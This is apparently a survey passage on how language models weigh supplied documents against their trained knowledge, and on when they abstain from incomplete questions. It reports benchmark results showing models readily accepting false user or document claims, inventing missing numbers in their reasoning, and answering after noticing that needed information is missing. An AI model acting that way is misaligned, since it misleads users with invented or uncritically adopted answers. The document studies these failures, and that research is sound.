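*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) uses false passages to separate faithfulness to a text from factual accuracy. Its counterfactual task pairs each of about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions with a fluent, multi-paragraph text that supports a wrong option. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the text describes wood as magnetic. The prompt instructs the model to use only the text, so the faithful answer is that wood is magnetic, while the factual answer is that it is buoyant.

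Ming and colleagues first recorded how models answered questions without a text. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the science questions right this way, but when given a false text, it gave the text's answer only 47.5% of the time. People gave the text's answer 95% of the time on a sample, so the texts were clear enough. The 18 models in the study date from September 2024 or earlier, so these results are out of date. The 47.5% figure also doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's other answers were factually correct and how many matched neither the facts nor the text, which would require a separate "neither" category.

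FaithEval has two other tasks. In the unanswerable task, a language model rewrites a passage to remove the evidence, and the right answer is "unknown". Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, was right on 75.8% of the original passages but 7.4% of the rewritten ones. In the inconsistent task, two passages give different answers, such as Richard Parker and William Shakespeare for the name of the tiger in *Life of Pi*, and the right answer is "conflict". The GPT-4 models averaged 89% on this task, and the Phi-3 models averaged 6%.

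The instruction to report conflicts lowered accuracy on questions with ordinary, consistent passages. When Ming and colleagues added it to such questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. An experiment should therefore include consistent passages with the same instructions. Without them, a model that reported a conflict every time would get a perfect score.

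*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FACTS Grounding, which uses real, unaltered documents to test whether long answers stay within a supplied text. It has 1,719 examples, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as medicine, law and finance, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The instructions forbid outside knowledge. Other language models judge whether the prompt supports every claim in the answer that needs support, and one unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail, even if it is true. Vague answers also fail, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by saying almost nothing.

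A faithful answer can still come from background knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that the model depended on the document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published these scores beside those from FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test of facts found in Wikipedia. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
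| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was somewhat worse at keeping to a document, so the two abilities don't always improve together. The two sets of scores come from different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the effect of providing a document. A low closed-book score can also reflect caution. GPT-5 mini answered only 16% of the closed-book questions correctly but declined to answer 68%.

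The newest score comes from the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, which reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.17%. This score isn't comparable to the 83.6% with which Gemini 2.0 Flash led early on, because the benchmark changed its judges and their instructions in between.

The current version averages the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, partly because models tend to favour their own outputs. Cheng and colleagues compared these judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. People had rated about a fifth of the answers as ungrounded, and the figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught roughly half of these and GPT-5 roughly two thirds. Differences of a few points between models near the top of the leaderboard therefore don't mean much.

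### Questions that need no passage

A reading test can fail if its questions can be answered without the text. In textual entailment, where a system judges whether a text supports or contradicts a claim, the simplest check is a hypothesis-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the claims without the texts. Since the label depends on the text, this classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. When Poliak and colleagues tried this on ten datasets in 2018, it did much better on several of them. People who write contradicting claims tend to use certain words, such as "nobody", and a classifier can learn these habits. A system given both the text and the claim can use the same shortcut, so a high score doesn't show that it compared them.

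The equivalent check for a language model is to remove the passage and count how many answers the model still gets right. When Majmudar and Filatova removed all the translated examples from their puzzles, the models still gave between 15% and 27% of the official answers. Some of the puzzles are about Swedish, Welsh and Turkish, which most British contestants don't know but which appear in the training data of large language models. Gemini got full marks on the Swedish and Welsh puzzles both before and after the targeted deletion, probably because of this training.

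Experimenters can discard questions that a model answers without help. For a test of web search, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. But another model may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without searching, and a newer one can probably answer more. The filter also tends to skew the test toward obscure facts. Experimenters can avoid both problems by recording each new model's closed-book answers and reporting results separately for the questions it could and could not answer.

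Questions that were in the training data are harder to catch. The Olympiad puzzles, for example, date from 2010 to 2025, and the organisers publish them online. A closed-book test can miss a memorised answer, because the model may recall it only when it sees the passage. To detect this, the experimenter can swap a name in the passage so that the published answer becomes wrong. If the model still gives that answer, it was probably relying on memory. Keeping questions private also helps, and half of FACTS Grounding is private for this reason.

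### Artificial conflicts and real documents

Most experiments on context-memory conflict use passages made for the experiment. Hagström and colleagues compared two such datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, with DRUID, a collection they built from real documents. CounterFact uses short templated sentences, such as "The capital of Japan is Stockholm". ConflictQA has longer passages, many of them written by language models. DRUID combines 1,329 claims from fact-checking organisations with evidence found on the web, giving 5,490 claim-passage pairs. Two people labelled each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither.

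Real evidence is often less clear than the evidence in artificial datasets, which are built on the assumption that every passage settles the question. For example, one claim in DRUID is that blood pressure apps can replace a cuff. One passage reports that scientists are testing an app that "could essentially replace" the cuff, while another explains that an app in an advertisement only stores readings from a separate device. About half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear side or didn't contain enough information to settle the claim.

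Conflicts were also less common in DRUID. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, supporting evidence contradicted the closed-book answer in 58% of cases, compared with 97% in CounterFact. The rate for everyday questions is probably lower than in DRUID, because fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute or get wrong.

Hagström and colleagues found that Llama and Pythia used evidence supporting a claim much more in artificial datasets than in DRUID. Evidence against a claim often made the models less likely to reject it in the artificial datasets, which rarely happened in DRUID. Their conclusion that artificial data inflate apparent context use therefore holds only for supporting evidence. An experimenter who used only artificial passages could conclude that models accept supporting evidence too readily and resist contrary evidence, when much of the pattern comes from how the passages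 were made. For instance, a language model wrote some of ConflictQA's supporting passages, which matched the answers such models would already give without them.

These results come from two fairly old models with under 10 billion parameters, so we can infer little from them about how much current models use evidence. The difference between artificial and real passages probably matters for newer models too, but it may not have the same size or direction.

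Real documents differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which feature affects a model's answer. In DRUID, both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suspect that this is because such sites discuss the claim more directly and assertively, but they found only a correlation. Individual features, such as how many words a passage shares with the claim, predicted little. To test a feature's effect, an experimenter could take one retrieved article and change only that feature, for example by rewriting a hedged sentence as a firm one. This would control what changes, as the Maribor swap does, while keeping the complexity of a real document.

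## Answers when the context contradicts what the model has learned

Early experiments on context-memory conflict gave opposite results. Models often ignored contradictory passages in a 2021 study but usually accepted them in a 2023 study. The two studies used different models, passages and questions, and later work suggests that all three affect whether a model accepts a contradictory passage, as does the task.

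### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues trained versions of T5, an older Google model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage (*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, 2021). They then replaced the answer in each passage with another name, date or number, usually of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

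The test covered only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched neither. After reading that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".)

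Larger models relied more on memory. Longpre and colleagues measured this with the memorization ratio, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4. The researchers recorded each model's closed-book answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace. The models then chose between their closed-book answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

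Two contrary passages were usually enough to change a model's answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts from the database Wikidata, the memorization ratio was between 2% and 16%, with GPT-4 at 9%. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, it ranged from 3% to 45%.

Xie and colleagues also gave the same models passages with swapped names. The models kept their closed-book answers far more often with these, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. In one sentence, London was the capital of the USA but still had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The models and questions were the same, so the difference must come from the passages, and Xie and colleagues attribute it to leftover clues like the monument, which make a swapped passage incoherent.

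But the style of the passages probably explains only part of the gap between 2021 and 2023. Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 on retrieved passages that often lacked the answer, which rewarded it for answering from memory. When they added swapped passages to the training data, the memorization ratio fell from 27% to 2% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 33% to 40%, so the model had also become better at finding answers in the passages.

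A model's background knowledge has more influence when passages in the context disagree. With one passage for the closed-book answer and one against it, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 43% and 65%. A model with no preference would score 50%, and ChatGPT scored 43%, so these results are weak evidence for the strong confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues describe. Uneven splits are better evidence. GPT-4 chose its closed-book answer 91% of the time when two of three passages supported it, but chose the opposing answer only 50% of the time when two of three supported that one. ChatGPT's figures were 86% and 70%.

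The order of the passages also mattered for some models. PaLM 2 kept its closed-book answer 39% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72% when that passage came last. GPT-4's rate hardly changed.

### Well-known facts and repeated evidence

PopQA includes many obscure people and works, and a model gives up a half-remembered fact more easily than a familiar one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured how firmly a model remembers a fact by asking the same question in seven different wordings. They grouped the answers by meaning and calculated

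S(Q) = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/7) ln(Nᵢ/7)

where Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. Seven matching answers score 0, the maximum. If one of the seven differs, the score is about −0.41, and seven different answers score about −1.95. Their group of strongly remembered questions had scores of −0.25 or higher, so it contained only questions on which all seven answers agreed.

The experimenters then gave six models short pieces of evidence for a different answer. For instance, a model might answer that the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes and then read that it has 15. All six models kept their closed-book answers more often when their memory of the fact was stronger.

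When given one sentence of contrary evidence, GPT-4 kept its closed-book answer on 13% of PopQA questions but on 50% of those in Natural Questions, which cover better-known subjects. The obscurity of many PopQA questions may partly explain why models seemed so receptive to contrary evidence in 2023.

On Natural Questions, GPT-4's rate fell from 50% to 17% when the same sentence appeared three times, and to 11% when two paraphrases followed the original. Three sentences with added detail, such as the title and date of the first episode, lowered it only to about 40%. Repetition did not help with every model, but paraphrases helped with all six.

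Repetition is a questionable reason for a model to give a claim more weight. A newspaper gives its readers no more reason to accept a sentence by printing it three times instead of once. The effect is harmless or even useful when a user only wants to know what the text states, but when the user wants the truth, someone could sway the model by rewording a false claim a few times.

When given one sentence of evidence on Natural Questions, Claude 3.5 chose the answer in that sentence 56% of the time, "uncertain" 42%, and its closed-book answer 2%. Its memorization ratio, which leaves out the uncertain answers, would be about 3%.

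### The same conflict in five tasks

Most of these experiments asked models to answer from a passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, kept the conflict the same and varied the task. They used questions with two or more acceptable answers, each backed by a real passage. For each model, they kept only questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected another across several wordings.

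One question is about the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a fishing village in southern India. Suppose the model answers "fishing" without the passage, but the passage lists jobs in IT, medicine, engineering and trading.

| Task | What the model has to do | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence listing the jobs |
| Passage only | Answer from the passage and ignore background knowledge | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
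| Own knowledge | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Combined | Use both the passage and background knowledge | Both answers |
| Two passages | Answer from this passage and another that supports fishing | Both answers |

Except in the copying task, the model chose from four options. A passage could agree with the model's closed-book answer, contradict it plausibly or contradict it implausibly. For plausible contradictions, Sun and colleagues used the real passage supporting the answer the model had rejected. For implausible ones, they had GPT-4o rewrite a passage to be unbelievable. For example, a model that attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a rolling boulder might read that Mars's gravity caused them, or that aliens made them at a dance party.

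Conflict made little difference to copying. On the passage-only task, GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. The paper describes this as the largest such gap among its six models, but its own results show larger ones for both Qwen models. The table gives the accuracy of four models, in percent:

| Model and task | Agreeing | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict |
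|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage only | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2, own knowledge | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, own knowledge | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own knowledge | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B, own knowledge | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |

The results are more worrying when the model is asked to answer from its own knowledge. Here, an answer counts as correct if it matches the one the model gave without a passage, whether or not that answer is true. GPT-5.2 kept to its original answer 89% of the time when the passage agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when a plausible passage disagreed. Absurd passages lowered this rate less, presumably because they were easier to dismiss. A user who attaches a report and asks the model to ignore it and give an independent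 opinion may therefore get the report's opinion instead. Asking in a new conversation without the report is safer.

So models mix the passage with their background knowledge even when asked to answer from only one of them. This may be partly because both sources rely on some of the same parts of the network. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that influential attention heads, the units that perform attention, often contribute to the use of both.

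Adding an explanation to a plausible passage made models follow the passage more. Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 70% to 86% when it was supposed to answer only from the passage, but fell from 26% to 4% when it was supposed to use its own knowledge. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation also helped on the first task, and did less harm on the second.

The models did badly at reporting both sides. In the combined task, the five smaller models picked exactly the two correct options in at most about 2% of plausible conflicts. When given two passages, they did so in at most about 10%. For GPT-5.2, Sun and colleagues report only a partial-credit score on the two-passage task, which was 59.7 for plausible conflicts and 66.6 for implausible ones. A model that always picked one correct option and nothing else would score 66.7.

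Some of the passage-only results are less reliable than they appear. OLMo2-13B got only 26% right with agreeing passages, about what guessing would give. When Sun and colleagues tested three wordings of the instructions, Mistral-7B did better with plausible conflicts than with agreeing passages under all three, the reverse of the main result. They state that the overall pattern held, but it held only on the own-knowledge task.

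Some questions also ask for more than the passages establish. A passage stating that many people in Kodimunai fish, or that many work in IT and other fields, doesn't establish which jobs are most common there. A careful reader could reject both answers, but the test doesn't offer that option.

### Models as graders

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers. The grader has to judge whether a response matches a reference answer, relying only on the text it is given. If the reference contradicts what the grader learned in training, the grader may mark a matching response as wrong.

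In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is whether someone can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The passage answers yes and recommends polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". The tested model repeated the passage's advice, including the statement that most causes of sudden tooth pain are easy to deal with at home. GPT-4o, the grader, marked this response as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The advice is dangerous, but the grader's job was to compare the response with the reference, and it was instructed not to check facts.

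GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on 50 responses was 0.79 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90. With so few responses, a handful of verdicts could account for the difference, and some of those verdicts may have nothing to do with background knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the steepest losses on the own-knowledge task, so Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be worse graders. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a grader, and its losses came from following the passage too much, whereas a biased grader follows its reference too little.

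The example still shows a risk for any test that uses false passages. A grader could penalize a model for faithfully reporting a false passage or reward it for correcting the passage. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a simple program can grade them, which is why Sun and colleagues switched to them for most of their tasks.

### One false sentence, three situations

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they put models in different situations. A model may see only the document, it may have already committed to an answer, or its instructions may specify which source to use. The experiments tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. Each document was a single sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film.

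When the document stood alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave its answer 98–99% of the time. In another version, the model's closed-book answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation. The user then announced that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. This lowered the rate to about 84–85%. On a subset of 100 questions, an instruction to use only the document gave 100%, and an instruction to use the model's own knowledge gave 6–8%. All figures are percentages:

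| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

A model that had committed to an answer was more likely to keep it if the subject was well known. Claude followed the document on 95% of the questions about the most obscure subjects and 72% of those about the most popular, and GPT-5.5's rates were almost identical. (The paper's discussion attributes GPT-5.5's 95% to well-known facts, but its results table lists it under obscure ones.) Gemini's rate hardly varied with popularity. It mostly ignored the document when the instructions asked for its own knowledge, so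 it could resist a false sentence but didn't do so by default.

A model's earlier answer seems to compete with a document only when it appears in the model's own conversational turn, as Jeripity Venkata concludes. When the prompt instead quoted the answer after "You said", GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98% of the time. But only the conversation with a real turn included a warning that a source disagreed, and that warning could account for some of the effect.

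The own-knowledge instruction also included a warning that the document might contain errors, while the document-only instruction contained no statement about the document's reliability. The drop from 100% to 6–8% therefore measures the combined effect of the instruction and the warning.

Both of those percentages also leave out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's closed-book answer. The breakdown by popularity implies that, with the own-knowledge instruction, Claude gave the document's answer to 5 of the 100 questions, its closed-book answer to 61, and a different answer to 34. The swing is still very large, but it doesn't mean that Claude went back to its closed-book answer on 92% of the questions.

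A program scored the answers by looking for matching text at least six characters long, so it could miss short surnames. It might also count an answer that mentioned the name given in the document but rejected it.

Closed-book accuracy was only 40–62%, and the experiment didn't check whether a model gave the same answer each time. A wrong answer can still be firmly stored, but many of these were probably guesses, and a document that replaces a guess barely conflicts with the model's memory. Some models followed the document much more often when their closed-book answer had been wrong. In the version with "You said", Llama did so on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 98% in both groups, so not knowing the answer doesn't fully explain why it accepted false sentences.

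### Why the passage-only results differ

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models followed the document whenever the instructions required it, as far as the scoring shows. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on a similar task. GPT-5.5 is newer, but the tests also differed in at least three important ways.

Jeripity Venkata's false answers were mostly believable, such as one real director in place of another, though a few were not, including one that named an Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul. The 31-point gap, by contrast, comes from passages deliberately made implausible using GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-14B lost 17 points with plausible conflicts and 46 with implausible ones, so plausibility can matter a great deal. But Mistral-7B did worse with the plausible passages, so plausibility can't be the only factor.

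A single sentence that names the director requires no inference. The passages Sun and colleagues used were often longer, and the model sometimes had to infer which option they supported. Hagström and colleagues found with DRUID that real evidence is often unclear. When the text doesn't settle the answer, a model may fall back on background knowledge.

The answer format probably matters as well. Sun's four options included the model's closed-book answer, which may have reminded the model of what it had learned, and any wrong choice counted as an error. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the model was given a sentence that contained an answer and had to write its own response. The final percentage left out answers that matched neither source.

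Nobody has changed these features one at a time on the same model, so we can't say how much each contributes. A recent model will probably report a short, clear and believable statement when the user asks for it, even if the statement is false. The evidence is much weaker for long or absurd documents, so a company that needs a model to report such documents accurately should test it on them.

### Users against documents

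In a real conversation, a user may also state an opinion that agrees or disagrees with the document. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families handle this, using multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, the prompt included a claim about the answer from the user, a claim from a document, both or neither. Each claim could be right or wrong.

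Each mathematics question contains everything needed to solve it, so its answer is the same no matter who comments on it. If a model correctly calculates 15, a user's claim that the answer is 12 is no reason to change that answer.

The experimenters estimated how much a correct claim from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a user's correct claim multiplied the odds by 7.9 and a document's by 10.5, a ratio of 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the document had more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, but it averaged about 0.9, so the preference for documents was usually mild.

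The preference was stronger in models after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. The preference almost disappeared when the claims were written to fit the question instead of following a bare template. This suggests that the label "document" influences models mainly when the claim has little content of its own.

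The models also often accepted false claims, which is a bigger concern. On average, they kept a correct answer only 31–41% of the time when given a wrong claim, and they replaced a wrong answer with a correct claim 78–90% of the time. Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable" for accepting correct and wrong claims alike.

This is partly an effect of the test, because most of the models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B got 50% of the mathematics questions right that way and 95% when it could reason. A model that is right only half the time, and can't check its answer, may have good reason to accept a correction. When Qwen3-8B could reason, it relied much less on the claims for mathematics questions, but not for common-sense questions.

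The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B kept its correct answers against wrong claims 45% of the time. This rose to 57% when the prompt instructed it to rely only on its own knowledge, and fell to 33% when the prompt instructed it to rely on the user.

Further training on examples with right, wrong and conflicting claims had a larger effect. With only wrong claims in the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning rose from 11% to 52%. But after a wrong answer, it adopted a correct claim only 65% of the time, down from 92%. With only correct claims in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 97% to 90%. The further training is therefore useful if wrong claims are common, but the original model would give more correct answers if the documents are nearly always right.

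## Answers when the needed context is missing, incomplete or irrelevant

Most conflict experiments give the model a passage that contains an answer, even if the answer is false. Real documents often don't contain an answer at all. A search may return a page on the right subject that omits the detail the user wants, and users often forget to mention something the answer depends on. The model can then abstain, ask for the missing detail, answer from background knowledge or invent an answer.

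### When a context is sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define the difference between a context that settles a question and one that merely concerns the same subject. For a context C and a question Q:

C is sufficient for Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C

A passage can be sufficient to answer a question even if the answer it gives is false. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, although the story about the room is a well-known myth. A passage explaining that the error can result from a mistyped address is relevant but insufficient.

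The definition of sufficiency doesn't mention the correct answer, so a system needs only the question to check whether the context is sufficient, and it can do this before it answers. Testing for textual entailment requires a particular claim.

Taken literally, the definition counts too many texts as sufficient. If a text says only "Ali lives in Paris" and the question is which country Ali lives in, "France" is a plausible answer. But Joren and colleagues class this text as insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. In practice, then, the text must also rule out rival answers. This is stricter than asking what a typical reader would infer, since most readers would assume France.

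### How often models answered, erred and abstained

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. The contexts were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers in each group:

| Model | Sufficient: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
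| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 2 / 14 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 5 / 13 | 23 / 62 / 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 54 / 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71 / 3 / 25 | 10 / 56 / 35 |

With so few questions, a single answer changes a percentage by almost two points, but the differences between the columns are still large. Claude gave two wrong answers when the context was sufficient and 19 when it wasn't.

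Comparisons with answers given without context are harder to interpret. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure covers all the questions in a dataset, while the second covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder anyway. On one set of multi-step questions, Mistral 7B answered wrongly 64% of the time without passages and 59% with them. Its correct answers rose from 7% to 29%, and its abstentions fell from 30% to 12%.

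Claude's abstention rate fell from 84% without passages to 52% with them. Part of this drop is desirable because some of the passages contained the answers, although Joren and colleagues treat such drops as a loss of the ability to abstain. The wrong answers to questions with insufficient context are better evidence of a problem.

Rashtchian and Juan suggest that extra context makes a model more confident, whatever the context contains. A partial passage can also supply a plausible wrong answer. Suppose a user asks where an obscure man named Bob was born. Without a passage, the model may have no candidate answer and respond "I don't know." A passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York links a place to Bob and to a birth, so the model may give New York as Bob's birthplace.

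The results in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) fit this second explanation. Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, received five passages per question and had to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining. When the passages were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. So related text alone doesn't make a model guess, at least when it is told to abstain if information is missing. When one passage contained a substituted name, such as the actress Anne Archer in place of the singer Tami Lynn, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers gave the substituted name.

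Setiawan told the models to use only the context and to abstain if it didn't contain enough information, but counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. By the definition above, the altered passage was sufficient, so a model that answered "Anne Archer" followed the instructions, and FaithEval would have marked it correct. The experiment does show that telling these models to abstain when information is missing won't make them check whether the information is true, so a user who also wants that check has to ask for it.

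### Questions with a missing condition

Sometimes only the user has the missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give their dog, which has a prescription for 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the user hasn't mentioned.

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a needed condition. Kirichenko and colleagues made more questions with missing conditions by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. A word problem about a shopping trip might shrink to "How much money does she have left?" The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A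 small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical cases. Model size hardly affected it. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average abstention rate, although larger models usually know more. On the linguistics puzzles with a high Question Damage Score, models also rarely abstained when the needed example was removed.

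Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were made from and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. When one of the models could write more reasoning, up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of incomplete problems and fell on another.

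The reasoning often included doubts that were absent from the final answer. In other cases the model made up the missing numbers and calculated with them. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention.

Training that rewards correct answers may explain some of the decline, but not all of it. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a model at successive stages of post-training. It abstained much less often on questions with missing conditions after the first stage, which trained it to imitate example answers and did not use rewards. They suspect the examples contained too few incomplete questions.

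AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores don't describe current systems. Work from 2026 still finds the problem in newer open-weight models and gives a better idea of where the process goes wrong.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model that answers an incomplete question may have failed to detect the gap, or it may have detected the gap and answered anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) distinguished these cases by using a second language model to check whether the reasoning mentioned missing or ambiguous information. The test questions came from a set of mathematics problems with deleted premises and from four parts of AbstentionBench.

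The original versions of both models detected that information was missing in about half of the questions but abstained on only about a fifth. Gu and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was an instruction to check for missing information. The second was further training that rewarded the model for abstaining on incomplete questions and answering complete ones correctly. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to write a verdict on whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if the verdict was no.

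The table shows the percentage of incomplete questions with each outcome. It counts every abstention as a case where the model detected the gap, which was true of all 200 abstentions that people checked.

| Model and version | Didn't notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, original | 55 | 27 | 19 |
| With the instruction | 44 | 4 | 53 |
| With reward training | 35 | 12 | 53 |
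| With Judge-Then-Solve | 11 | 0 | 89 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking, original | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| With the instruction | 27 | 7 | 66 |
| With reward training | 31 | 6 | 64 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 27 | 1 | 72 |

Models sometimes notice that a question is missing information and answer it anyway, but even in the original models, most failures came from not noticing. A simple instruction eliminated much of the tendency to answer after noticing. For Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve eliminated almost all the rest, but it detected missing information no more often than the instruction did. With it, Qwen still answered more than a quarter of the incomplete questions without mentioning that anything was missing.

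However, Judge-Then-Solve lowered DeepSeek's correct answers on complete questions from 91.8% to 86.8% and Qwen's from 97.5% to 93.4%, largely because the models declined some questions they could have answered. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on the use. Someone asking about medicine may prefer a needless follow-up question to an invented dose, but a student practising algebra may not.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) found that models first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept writing. In a comparison with 83 people, the participants took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. The models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones, though the statistical evidence for that was weak.

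Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small models with a reward that penalised text written after the gap had come up:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in its tenth sentence and correctly abstains. The reward is 0.625 if its reasoning stops after 40 sentences and about 0.92 if it stops after 12.

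After training, the reasoning was 44% shorter on average. Abstention improved by 14.7% according to the paper's abstract and by 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points, compared with nine points with a simple length penalty.

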